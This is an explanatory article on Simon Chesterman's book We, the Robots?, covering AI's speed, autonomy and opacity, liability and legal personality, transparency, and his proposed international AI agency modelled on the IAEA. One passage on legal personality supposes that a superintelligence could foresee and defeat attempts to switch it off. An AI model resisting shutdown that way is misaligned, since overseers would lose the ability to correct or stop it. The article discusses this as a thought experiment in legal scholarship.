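# Simon Chesterman's We, the Robots? and the proposal for an international AI agency

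## The book and its account of why AI is hard to regulate

*We, the Robots?* (2021) is a book by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman about why governments find artificial intelligence (AI) hard to control and what law can do about it. Its best-known proposal is an international agency for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Chesterman was dean of law at the National University of Singapore when the book came out, and he came to the subject from international law rather than computing. His earlier books dealt with situations in which public authority had broken down, been stretched or passed into other hands: humanitarian intervention, the temporary administration of collapsed states, private military companies, and the powers that intelligence agencies claimed in response to terrorism.

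The book has three parts. Part I covers the challenges, with a chapter each on speed, autonomy and opacity. Part II covers the tools that lawyers already have or have proposed: rules on responsibility, legal personality for AI systems, and transparency. Part III covers possibilities, including new rules, new institutions and the use of AI to enforce the law. The chapters of Part I grew out of articles that Chesterman first circulated in 2019 and 2020, which contain many of the same cases.

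Chesterman's diagnosis depends largely on his definition of regulation as public control of a set of activities. The word can also mean any influence on behaviour, or only the detailed rules that officials issue under a statute. In his sense, control includes rules and standards, but also taxes, subsidies, professional accreditation and supervised self-regulation. It is public if the body exercising it has some connection, however loose, to the state, as a legislature, a court or an intergovernmental organisation does. His concern is therefore that when an AI system takes over an activity, the public body that would normally control that activity no longer can. He leaves aside other kinds of problems, such as mass unemployment.

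The book is mainly about narrow AI, meaning software that does particular tasks people used to do, such as driving a car or scoring a loan application. Chesterman mostly leaves aside general AI, a system able to do any intellectual task that a human can, though he thinks there is a real chance that such a system would put its own priorities above human ones.

The book's central claim is that if regulation means public control, states have to do it. Technology companies already set many of the standards, and Chesterman expects them to set more, but he thinks standards work best when a publicly accountable body endorses them. No state can regulate AI alone, however. A harmful system can cross borders, and investigators may be unable to link it to any country. Strict rules in one country can also drive developers to another. In 2018, a Singapore government committee worried that being the first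 country with specific rules on criminal liability for AI might put off the industry's top firms.

States usually address this kind of problem through international law, as they do with pandemics and climate change. The preface is pessimistic about doing so for AI because China and the United States, which lead its development, are for different reasons among the states most wary of letting international institutions constrain their economies or independence. In 2021, they therefore had little interest in making global rules, even though they had the most leverage over them.

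### Speed

Speed was a problem for regulators well before AI was. Chesterman (2020), in *Move Fast and Break Things*, starts with divorce records. These were public in principle, but the only copy was on paper in a government office, so a neighbour or an employer was unlikely to go and look. Lawyers call this protection "practical obscurity", and it had made a legal safeguard unnecessary. Once the records became searchable online, the protection disappeared, although their legal status had not changed.

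High-frequency trading removed another safeguard of this sort, the time it takes a person to make a deal. Algorithms buy and sell shares or derivatives in fractions of a second, making tiny profits on a huge number of trades, and in theory the rules for human brokers apply to them too. US share prices began to collapse at 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010. Within 15 minutes the Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points, almost a tenth of its value, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $40 to one cent. By three o'clock most prices had recovered. Government investigators concluded that a mutual fund had tried to sell a large number of futures contracts, and that the trading programs handling the sale had found no ordinary buyers and passed the contracts back and forth among themselves. More than 27,000 contracts changed hands in fourteen seconds.

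Exchanges already had circuit breakers, which halt trading after prices fall by a set percentage. These date from the aftermath of the 1987 crash and were meant to give frightened people time to think. After 2010 regulators tightened them, adding a limit for individual stocks that move more than 10 per cent in five minutes and lowering the threshold for the whole market to a 7 per cent fall against a daily benchmark. The European Union went further and made trading firms disclose how their algorithms work and who controls them. Chesterman finds the use of circuit breakers odd here, because they are meant to restore rational decisions and the problem with trading programs is not generally irrationality. At best, a pause gives humans time to find out what the programs are doing.

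Almost five years after the crash, police arrested a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, for his part in it. Sarao had used an automated program to place $200 million of fake orders, modify them 19,000 times and cancel them before anyone could accept, which drove prices down. He pleaded guilty. The program had worked as he intended, so the crash is a poor example of machines running out of control, and Chesterman accepts that one can hardly blame it on algorithms. A weaker point still holds: the market moved too fast for anyone to intervene, and the authorities took years to identify Sarao's role.

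Competition law provides a better example. An authority that suspects price-fixing has traditionally had to prove some meeting of minds between the sellers. If every seller runs software that instantly matches a rival's price cut, nobody gains by cutting, and the programs may end up raising prices in parallel. Customers pay more, as they would under a cartel, but there is no agreement to prove. Speed here produces the harm without the conduct that the rule forbids, rather than just making the rule awkward to enforce.

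Regulators could try to slow trading and pricing systems with artificial delays. Chesterman doubts that this can last, because much of these systems' value comes from their speed.

### Autonomy

Many laws assume that there will always be a person to hold responsible, as there was in Sarao's case. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, for example, provides that every moving vehicle "shall have a driver". *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (Chesterman 2019) distinguishes automated functions such as cruise control, which a driver supervises, from autonomous ones, in which the system makes decisions without human input. Its main argument is that autonomy raises separate questions of practicality, morality and legitimacy, which the book uses to sort regulatory problems.

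Driverless cars mostly raise questions of practicality. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The car's software detected her but classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. It determined that emergency braking was necessary 1.3 seconds before impact, but Uber had disabled that function to avoid erratic driving. That left the braking to the safety driver. The system had no way to alert the driver, who police concluded had most likely been watching a streamed singing competition.

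The industry grades cars from level zero, where the human does everything, to level five, where no human has to be present. This car was in theory level two, which meant that its driver had to watch the road throughout. The driver seems to have treated it as level three, where drivers can let their attention wander until the car signals them to take over. People are bad at staying alert when they have nothing to do, and several manufacturers have said they will skip level three for this reason. These are all problems of risk management, and few people object in principle to a car that drives itself safely. Chesterman thinks civil law needs to be amended, rather than replaced, to deal with who pays when one crashes.

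The US Department of Defense defines autonomous weapons as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. On practical grounds alone they might be welcome, since soldiers commit many war crimes out of fatigue, fear or anger, which machines don't feel. Chesterman gives little weight to the arguments that no programmer could foresee every situation on a battlefield or that a machine could never recognise a surrender, because engineers may solve those problems. He takes seriously the objection that someone who decides to kill should have to confront that choice and answer for it afterwards, and that with an autonomous weapon nobody would. This objection would hold even if the weapon worked perfectly. Cruise missiles and drones also keep the killer at a distance, but Chesterman argues that a drone operator still makes the decision, whereas the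 operator of a fully autonomous weapon would be psychologically absent as well. Under the book's morality lens, the question is whether to prohibit a use of AI altogether, which Chesterman calls a red line.

Chesterman draws on his earlier work on private armies. A 1989 treaty tried to ban mercenaries and defined them by their desire for private gain, which is very hard to prove, and few states signed. In 2008 government experts meeting at Montreux in Switzerland produced a document stressing that a state keeps its obligations under international law whoever does its fighting, and that it may not outsource some activities. Chesterman takes from this the idea of an inherently governmental function, a power that the state may not hand to contractors or machines. He also observes that opposition to autonomous weapons tends to be strongest among the states least able to build them, which is an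 example of the preface's complaint about global rules.

Legitimacy becomes an issue when public authorities let software decide people's rights and obligations. In 2015 Australia began a welfare programme, nicknamed Robo-debt, that calculated overpayments and demanded the money back. Its rules were incomplete transcriptions of complicated law, and around one in five people received debt notices in error. Correct rules would have fixed that problem. An English tax case from 2018 is a clearer example because the taxpayer's objection did not depend on a computer error. Facing a charge for late filing, he objected that the notice sent to him was computer-generated and bore no officer's name. The statute allowed "an officer of the Board" to issue such notices, and the judge took this to mean a real, "flesh and blood" officer.

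### Opacity

A named official is little help to a citizen if the official cannot explain the decision either. In *Through A Glass, Darkly*, Chesterman (2020) distinguishes three reasons why a system may be hard to explain. It may be complex, so that only specialists can follow it. It may be proprietary, with an owner who keeps its workings secret to protect an investment. Or it may be naturally opaque because it uses machine learning, which finds patterns in data rather than following steps set by a programmer. Google's programmers could not explain how AlphaGo, their program for the board game Go, came up with the strategies that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

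Courts can call experts to explain a complex system and can order the owner of a secret one to disclose it. Neither step works when a system is naturally opaque. In *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, a short post based on the article, Chesterman writes that the options for such systems are to find a new form of explanation, accept having none, or keep the machine out of the decision.

Chesterman's main example is the sentencing of Eric Loomis, whom police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested in 2013 after a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a stolen vehicle. Before sentencing, the court ordered a risk assessment from a program called COMPAS, which uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score the likelihood of further crime from one to ten. The company that makes COMPAS treats the algorithm as a trade secret,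 so Loomis could see his scores but not how the program had reached them. The judge cited the scores in ruling out probation and imposing six years in prison.

The evidence on whether COMPAS predicts better than judges is disputed. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS was right about reoffending in nearly two thirds of cases, but that among people who did not reoffend, it had labelled African Americans high-risk almost twice as often as whites. Critics attacked the analysis, and some pointed to repeated findings that data-driven assessments beat professional judgment. Suppose that COMPAS does predict better. In medicine, a good enough record would be sufficient reason to use it. Regulators approve drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, provided that trials show a net benefit, and patients hear about the risks before they agree to treatment.

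A criminal sentence needs a different kind of justification. A risk score describes people who resemble the defendant on a few variables, but the defendant may be nothing like the average member of that group. Chesterman notes that applying the group's statistics to one person is the definition of stereotyping. The state should also generally punish people for crimes they have committed, not for crimes that others like them tend to commit. Appeal courts look for errors in a judge's reasons, so a defendant who cannot find out why the score was high has very little to appeal against.

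Loomis appealed and lost. The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought it was enough that he could check the answers he had given to the program. It also reasoned that the trial judge had not relied on anything withheld from Loomis alone, since the judge did not know how COMPAS worked either. But it required future reports to carry a written warning about the program's secrecy and the limits of its accuracy.

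The case is an imperfect test of Chesterman's hardest claim, because COMPAS was secret rather than naturally opaque. Its score for violent reoffending came from an equation that weighed a history of violence and noncompliance against age, age at first arrest and education. The company could have disclosed the equation, and a court could have ordered it to. Judges who tolerate secrecy they could end with an order seem unlikely to object to opacity that no order could remove.

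Wisconsin's lawyer argued during the appeal that a judge's head is a black box too. The comparison has some merit, since auditors can rerun an algorithm with the defendant's sex or race changed to see whether the score moves, and no one can do that to a judge. But judges have to give their reasons in public, where a higher court can overturn them, and Chesterman wants to protect this part of the process. Wrong decisions call for better testing and discriminatory ones for audits, but neither is enough when the defect is the lack of reasons itself. In those cases, a human being has to be able to take responsibility for the decision.

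### How well the scheme holds up

Chesterman concedes in the book's introduction that many problems of speed are "practical rather than conceptual" and arise with technologies other than AI. The divorce records needed only a database, and the 2010 crash involved a human manipulator. Courts also have long experience with trade secrets and with experts who are hard to understand. In the *Book review* from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the reviewer found no groundbreaking insights but thought the book's treatment of process legitimacy was perhaps its most original idea.

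The three categories are still useful because they separate problems that need different remedies. Speed takes away the time a public body needs to step in, autonomy takes away the person it could hold responsible, and opacity takes away the reasons it could examine. A circuit breaker would not have helped Loomis, and publishing the trading programs' code would not by itself have halted the crash. The problems are also worse in combination. A regulator might cope with any one of them alone, but pricing software that reacts instantly, acts without instructions and cannot be inspected could keep prices high without any authority ever detecting it.

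The scheme looks weakest where it treats speed as mainly a practical problem. Susser (2022) argues in *Decision Time* that designers of decision-making systems must consider how fast a judgment ought to be made, which is a question of values as well as capacity. The United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* adds that AI can generate government decisions faster than any court could review them. If that is right, speed can damage legitimacy as well as markets. Chesterman's three lenses can easily accommodate this point, but he developed them for autonomy, and his examples of speed come mostly from commerce and the internet.

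The division between narrow and general AI has aged less well. By 2026 a single model could write software, summarise case law and interpret images, and companies were running such models as agents that carry out long series of steps with little supervision. Each of Chesterman's examples has a specific purpose, such as driving, killing or sentencing, and a regulator can tell from that purpose which lens applies. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so the regulator must either assess it in each use or judge it before anyone knows what the uses will be.

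## Who answers for harm: responsibility, personality and transparency

Chesterman thinks lawyers already have most of what they need to deal with harm from AI. He writes in the book's introduction that existing norms, "suitably interpreted", can handle many of the problems, and later that current civil liability rules will cover most of what AI does in the private sector. In Part II he tests this claim, beginning with the rules on who pays for an injury.

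### One injury under four sets of rules

If a self-driving car injures a pedestrian and she sues for negligence, she has to prove that someone owed her a duty of care, that this person was careless, and that the carelessness caused her injury. A driver who has to watch the road, as at level two of automation or below, clearly owes her that duty. At levels three and four, Chesterman argues, the driver's standard of care falls as the manufacturer takes over control of the car, and at level five there may be no driver to sue. An employer may owe a duty too. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of the Tempe crash, on undisclosed terms, and Chesterman takes the settlement as implicit recognition that Uber was liable.

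Negligence is hard to prove when software is driving the car. NTU (2025), an article from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, points out that developers often refuse to reveal their code and may be unable to explain what a machine-learning system did. It concludes that traditional negligence law won't work for driverless cars and that regulators may have to impose strict liability on manufacturers.

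Under strict liability the pedestrian has to prove only that the car injured her, not that anyone was at fault. Germany and Japan already apply this rule to the owners of ordinary cars and make them carry insurance, and lawyers there are debating whether to move the burden to manufacturers. In *Release of Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a committee of the British Columbia Law Institute, a Canadian law reform body, rejects strict liability as the sole answer for harm caused by AI.

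Product liability makes the manufacturer pay, and in the United States sometimes the retailer, but the pedestrian has to prove that the car was defective. If she blames an American car's design, she has to show that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced a foreseeable risk. For the Tempe car, a lawyer could have suggested leaving the emergency braking switched on. This argument would be much harder to make about a flaw in a trained model, because she would need to show how the developers could have trained a safer one. Chesterman admits that the test has caused trouble in cases about cutting-edge technology, though he thinks courts can manage. Volvo's chief executive promised in 2015 to accept full liability for crashes in autonomous mode, which Chesterman found somewhat disingenuous because product liability law in various countries already held manufacturers to a high standard.

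In *Responsibility*, the book's chapter on liability, Chesterman (2021) considers insurance more important than novel legal theories, and less studied. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 shows why it matters. An injured pedestrian has to show that an insured car was driving itself and caused the accident. The car's insurer pays her and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, so she doesn't have to argue with a company about defects. If the car is uninsured, the owner has committed a crime and must pay her instead. New Zealand, Israel and Sweden, among others, go further and compensate people injured on the road regardless of fault.

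As cars take over the driving, Chesterman expects claims to move from drivers to manufacturers, who will buy more product liability insurance and raise the price of cars, so drivers will probably still bear the cost. He also thinks most of the supposedly new problems have old equivalents. For example, a hacker who crashes a car is in much the same legal position as a stranger who cuts its brake cables.

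Chesterman ends the liability chapter less confidently. In it he predicts that AI will produce "accountability gaps", and gives the example of a child killed by an unidentified drone. John Zerilli (2022), a legal scholar at the University of Edinburgh, objected in the *Sydney Law Review* that this is a hit-and-run, where the law is clear but nobody knows whom to apply it to. He also doubted that a machine's self-taught behaviour could break the chain of causation between its maker and the harm. He imagines a robot vacuum cleaner whose programmer rewards it for keeping its front sensors away from furniture, so it learns to drive backwards and keeps hitting things. No one told it to drive backwards, but a manufacturer should foresee that sort of failure and can be liable for it.

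If untraceable drones became common, these could be gaps in public control, the book's subject, even though Zerilli is right that they are not gaps in legal doctrine. The remedy would again be a form of insurance, such as the fund that compensates British victims of untraced drivers.

Later legislation mostly supports Chesterman's view that liability law needs amending rather than replacing, but it shows that interpreting existing law was not enough. In 2024 the European Union revised its Product Liability Directive, and the new rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI, now counts as a product, so its developer can be liable without fault for death, injury or damage to property. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the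 victim shows that the defect or link is likely. These provisions address much of the NTU article's complaint about black boxes.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that depend on fault, such as one from a job applicant rejected by a biased program. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. National rules of fault and proof still govern these claims, so a person harmed by an AI system's decision has much less help than someone injured in a collision.

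### Responsibility that cannot be passed on

Chesterman thinks criminal law handles self-driving cars less well than civil law does, because its purpose is to assign blame and most traffic offences are aimed at a human driver. At first, legislators still required a human driver or operator. Germany required the person in the seat to stay alert, and California required a licensed remote operator when the car was empty. Britain has since gone further. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the person in the driving seat immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself and makes a company accountable to the regulator instead. Arizona had no such rule when Herzberg died, and prosecutors there charged the safety driver, not Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

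The book's other approach is to limit who can pass responsibility on, using non-delegable duties, whose holders stay liable even when someone else does the work. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority owed her a duty it could not delegate, so it would be liable if the contractor's staff had been careless. A court could treat a hospital that relies on a diagnostic program in the same way, but it would still have to decide what counts as careless work by a program.

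Command responsibility is the military counterpart. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders answer for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This is hard to apply to an autonomous weapon because a machine has no criminal intent, so there may be no crime by a subordinate for the commander to answer for, and there is nobody to punish. The duty to supervise transfers more easily, since a commander can refuse to deploy a weapon that nobody can control. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US Defense Department training centre, warns that leaders may use confidence scores and layers of procedure as a "moral car wash", and calls for reasserting human command rather than prohibiting military AI.

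Zerilli accepts that war crimes committed through autonomous weapons would be hard to prosecute. Chesterman thinks this difficulty should outweigh better performance by the weapons, but Zerilli doubts it. He thinks a rational person would choose a low chance of being killed by a machine over a high chance of being killed by a soldier who has wrestled with his conscience. They disagree about whether holding someone responsible for a killing has value apart from preventing wrongful killings.

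The rule against outsourcing inherently governmental functions is stricter than the duty in *Woodland*, because a state may not hand these functions over even if it stays liable. Chesterman applies the idea mainly to the discretion of public officials. Zerilli found the boundaries between the book's categories unclear in places. For example, the book discusses outright bans on facial recognition under legitimacy, although a ban looks more like a red line.

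### Making the machine a legal person

When there is no one to sue for harm caused by a machine, some lawyers would make the machine itself the defendant. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for repairing any damage they caused. Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, Chesterman (2020) has little doubt that a state could confer it on an AI system, since India recognises temples as persons and New Zealand recognises a river. He asks whether a state should, and separates two reasons that advocates tend to mix. The instrumental reason is that it would be convenient to have someone to blame when things go wrong or to reward when they go right. The inherent reason is that a system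 might deserve the status because it had come to resemble the people who already have it.

Advocates of the instrumental argument usually compare AI systems to companies, which can own property, make contracts and be sued. If the car that hit the pedestrian were a legal person, she could sue it, but she would collect nothing unless it had assets. The manufacturer could pay into a fund on the car's behalf, but that would amount to insurance. Without such a fund, the manufacturer would have shifted its risk onto an entity that couldn't pay. Companies also shield their shareholders from liability, and legislators tolerate this because it encourages investment. Chesterman's deeper objection is that a company consists of human beings and acts through them, whereas humans only create an AI system.

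Machines also do not need legal personality to do business, since trading programs already make contracts with each other on behalf of people. When one such trade went wrong in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known and did not need to treat the software as a party.

Punishment suits AI even less well. The book recounts how a Norman court had a pig executed at Falaise in 1386 for killing a child. Punishing a machine might likewise satisfy a desire for retribution, but the other usual purposes of punishment don't require finding it guilty. Regulators can stop a dangerous system by recalling the product or revoking a licence. In 2023, for example, California suspended the permits of the driverless taxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a street. A fine deters a company because its managers want to avoid the loss,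 but it would influence an AI system only if it were programmed to maximise money. Rehabilitating an AI system would amount to debugging it, which engineers can do without a conviction.

The argument about reward has produced more litigation. Most copyright systems require a human author, and some countries protect machine-made work without making the machine its owner. Since 1988, Britain has treated the person who made the "arrangements necessary" for a computer-generated work as its author. In 2019, a Chinese court stopped a company from copying a financial report that a Tencent program had written.

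Patents are harder, because an inventor must have conceived the invention and an employer cannot simply take the inventor's place. In 2019 the American Stephen Thaler tested this by filing patent applications in Britain, Europe and the United States that named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. The British patent office accepted that DABUS had created the inventions but refused the application because an inventor had to be a natural person. The European office objected, among other things, that a machine had no family name or address. Chesterman found these decisions formalistic. The European office also rejected a comparison with employees because people own machines rather than employ them, which reminded him of older property law, under which people could own other people.

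Courts have since confirmed most of what the patent offices decided. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled against Thaler in 2022, as did the UK Supreme Court in 2023. An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but a full bench reversed the decision the next year. South Africa granted a patent in 2021, but its system does not examine whether an invention deserves one. On copyright, a federal appeals court in Washington held in 2025 that American law requires a human author. By then, a Beijing court had given copyright in an AI-generated image to the man who wrote the prompts. Chesterman's verdict has therefore held up, but these rules may still leave an invention without any patent if no human conceived it.

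Ryan Abbott (2022), a law professor at the University of Surrey, called the book bold and ambitious and its road map for regulators worth following, although he had led the legal campaign for DABUS. He noted Chesterman's rejection of legal personality, and that personality might become necessary later, but did not argue the point. Because driverless taxis and the image generator DALL-E 2 had arrived within a year of the book's publication, he thought anyone who still considered regulation premature looked like a Luddite.

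The inherent argument starts from the fact that slaves and married women once lacked full legal personality, which societies came to see as an injustice. But courts have refused to extend that status even to chimpanzees. In 2014 a New York court did not dispute evidence that chimpanzees are self-aware, but reasoned that they could not hold the right to liberty because they could not bear duties. Chesterman finds this reasoning curious, since infants cannot bear duties either, but he thinks the ruling is a bad sign for the case for machine personality. He also warns of what two American scholars call the "android fallacy", the tendency to credit a machine with human qualities because it has a face, a voice or a name.

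Chesterman concludes in both the article and the book's personality chapter that these arguments are "too simple and too complex". They are too simple because "AI" covers a wide range of systems with no clear line at which personality would begin, and too complex because many rely on an unstated assumption that machines will one day become like people. If a particular system did need to be a legal person, its owners could use an existing form such as the company.

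Superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field, might supply another instrumental reason for giving AI legal personality. Such a system could foresee any attempt to switch it off, so many writers would rather give it values compatible with ours than rely on a kill switch. Legal systems help teach their subjects morality, and Chesterman wonders whether bringing AI within one early on could help instil such values. He offers this as a thought experiment and admits there is no guarantee a superintelligence would reciprocate.

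Chesterman has kept to this position. In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), he writes that most legal systems could grant AI personality, that none must, and that all should refrain for now. He also sets out other options, including a law reserving personality for humans and their institutions, and a limited status in which a system may act for people but never in its own name. He is less careful about consciousness, stating flatly that machines do not suffer while admitting that we do not understand consciousness even in ourselves. If the admission is right, the statement is too confident. His policy does not depend on that statement, however, because he thinks the law could forbid destroying lifelike robots without making them persons, much as animal cruelty laws protect animals. English law is still consistent with his position. In June 2026, the law firm Trowers & Hamlins wrote that English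 law does not recognise AI as a legal person and that Parliament had no proposal before it to change that.

### Explanations, assessments and audits

Roger Brownsword (2022), a professor of law at King's College London, thought that the book's tools answer its three challenges of speed, autonomy and opacity only "somewhat obliquely". A reader might expect advice on slowing AI down, restricting it or making it explicable, but Brownsword found that only the transparency chapter answers a challenge this directly. He read the chapters on responsibility and personality as a fallback for regulators who cannot stop AI from becoming more autonomous.

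The criticism is largely fair. Rules on compensating people for injuries do not make a car less autonomous, though an insurer that charges more for a dangerous car gives its maker a reason to improve it. Speed gets the least attention. Clearer liability for accidents will not help customers if pricing programs keep prices high without any agreement to do so.

Transparency addresses opacity directly, but Chesterman thinks regulators have settled for too little of it. They increasingly accept an explanation after a decision has gone against someone, rather than requiring the decision-making process to be open. European data protection law gives people a right to such an explanation. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice strengthened that right when it held that an Austrian woman, whom a phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check, was entitled to an intelligible account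 of how the system had used her data. She knew about the refusal, but someone whom an advertising program never shows a job vacancy may never suspect that a decision was made, and so would not know to question it.

Chesterman therefore wants checks that do not depend on a complaint. An impact assessment requires an organisation to consider whom a system could harm, and how, before using it. Canada requires one from federal departments that automate administrative decisions, and imposes stricter safeguards, including human involvement, as the likely impact rises. An audit examines the system's results and can reveal a pattern that no individual could see. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare how the tools treat applicants of different sexes and races. Chesterman also proposes an ombudsperson for harms that other bodies miss.

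These checks have limits too. Regulators have to decide what to disclose, when and to whom, and a company that knows exactly how a system works may learn to game it. An audit also would not have given Loomis the reasons for his score.

### Regulation by AI

If AI systems are too fast and complex for human inspectors, other AI systems could do some of the inspecting. The book considers two versions of this, according to Darren Grayson Chng's (2022) review for the Society for Computers and Law. Developers can build legal requirements into software from the start, and systems can report on their own compliance, including by checking themselves for bias. Brownsword sees some promise in this, but also a growing risk that no human is in control or accountable.

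Chesterman sets the limit in much the same place. In *Regulation by AI?* (2021), he observes that China's rules on what AI may do are among the least developed, but that it is a leader in using AI in the courtroom. He worries that this treats law as a device for producing correct results and the people before the court as means to that end. Law is also a way for people to argue about what the rules should be, through institutions accountable to them. A monitoring program could properly alert a competition authority to suspicious prices, but the authority would still have to decide whether anyone had broken the law, give its reasons, and defend them if the companies appealed.

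## How the proposed international AI agency would work

The book's eighth chapter, *New Institutions* (2021), deals with AI systems that cause harm from another country or from a place that nobody can identify. Such harm is hard to punish because a regulator, such as a competition authority, can only punish companies within its reach. Chesterman found that governments, companies and international bodies had broadly agreed on about half a dozen norms for AI but had put far less effort into working out how to apply them. He proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency (IAIA), which he describes as hypothetical.

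In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, an article that draws heavily on the book, Chesterman (2021) gives the agency only a small role in regulating AI. He thinks comprehensive global regulation is unrealistic and probably undesirable. He would have industry write the standards for risks that developers can manage, because standards change faster than legislation. The agency would be responsible for a short list of global red lines, or outright bans. He would leave enforcement to states, which have the courts, police and regulators.

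Industry standards already give developers and regulators a common vocabulary. For example, an association of engineers defined the levels of driving automation. A court in a negligence case can also use a standard to decide what a reasonable developer would have done.

Chesterman doubts, however, that an industry can enforce prohibitions on itself. The usual counterexample is a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where more than a hundred biologists drew up guidelines for gene-splicing and postponed the experiments they could not safely contain. Many governments soon turned the guidelines into laws or funding conditions. But almost all of those biologists worked for public institutions, and most of the world's leading researchers could fit in one meeting. AI developers are more numerous and more varied, and they compete with each other. A 2017 meeting at the same conference centre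 produced a set of AI principles, which became one of dozens of such documents. Google set up an outside advisory council on its technology in March 2019 and closed it less than two weeks later.

### What existing law and institutions lack

To enforce a red line, international law needs a rule that binds states, a way to attribute a violation to a particular state, and consequences for that state. Chesterman finds international law weak in all three areas.

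States are generally free to do anything they have not agreed to give up. Without a treaty on AI, a state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory don't harm other states, and must warn them of impending harm. If it has taken that care, it is not responsible for an accident or for the malicious act of a rogue programmer. Some treaties are stricter. Under a 1972 convention, a state must pay for any damage on the ground caused by a satellite launched from its territory, even if no one was careless. Chesterman calls this an interesting model but does not include it in his proposed agency.

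A state is responsible for the acts of people and entities that exercise governmental authority, even when they exceed their instructions. Chesterman reads this rule as covering AI systems that government departments and their contractors use. It does not cover a private company's system, for which the state is responsible only if it failed to take care. Before an act can be attributed to a state, investigators also have to find its source, which is often difficult in cybercrime too.

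International law also has no police force. Chesterman calls this weakness "a feature, not a bug", because fewer states would accept stricter laws or join stronger institutions. The same trade-off limits his proposal, since every power he gives the agency is another reason for the United States or China to stay out.

Other writers and governments had looked to existing bodies as models. The lawyer Jacob Turner suggested the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit in which governments, companies and technical experts jointly run the internet's address system. ICANN's overlap with the AI industry makes it an attractive model, but it only coordinates domain names and settles disputes about them. Chesterman thinks a body for AI has to do more than technical coordination.

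In December 2018, Canada and France announced an expert panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. It became the Global Partnership on AI, with a secretariat at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich democracies. The United States first refused to join because of the possible effect on business, then agreed to join, citing the need to check China's approach to AI. Chesterman suspects that excluding China was a major motive for the partnership, and he worries that it could split the governance of AI in two. He objects to this panel's politics more than to expert panels in general. His own plan includes periodic reviews of progress towards general AI, which a panel like the climate one could carry out.

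The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency that began in 1865 by coordinating telegraphs, could host negotiations on norms. But proposals to give it a larger role in regulating internet content alarmed many people, who feared restrictions on the flow of information. Chesterman expects a similar reaction if the union, or the UN itself, takes on an operational role in AI.

### How the IAEA got its inspectors

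Chesterman prefers the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model because it dealt openly with the politics of who may hold a dangerous technology. The IAEA was the second attempt to do so. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes how the first, an American plan from 1946, failed. Advisers following the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's lead proposed an Atomic Development Authority with a worldwide monopoly over most of the nuclear industry. If the authority owned the materials and plants needed for a bomb, it would have less need to catch others misusing them. The advisers thought inspection was a poor method of control, although according to another Department of Energy history, the IAEA uses it now.

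Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the UN that June, added a demand for "immediate and certain" punishment of violators, which no state could veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first and measures to enforce it afterwards, and it would not give up its veto. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's archive that show he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946. But he had started a crash programme to build a bomb the year before, and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, was denouncing Baruch's plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report containing the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because of the Soviet veto in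 the Security Council.

By the time the United States tried again, the Soviet Union had tested its own weapons. In *Atoms for Peace*, a speech to the UN General Assembly, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction, to an international agency. The agency would guard this stock and allocate it for use in medicine, agriculture and electricity generation. Eisenhower thought a great virtue of the plan was that it could begin without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of setting up worldwide inspection.

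The IAEA statute, in force since 1957, gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" they need, and to anyone who works with materials under safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection. But these rights apply only to projects the agency assists and to arrangements that states ask it to cover. The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* made safeguards compulsory for most of the world. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, they have a right to take part in exchanges of peaceful nuclear technology. States that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons, but they promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests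 at risk.

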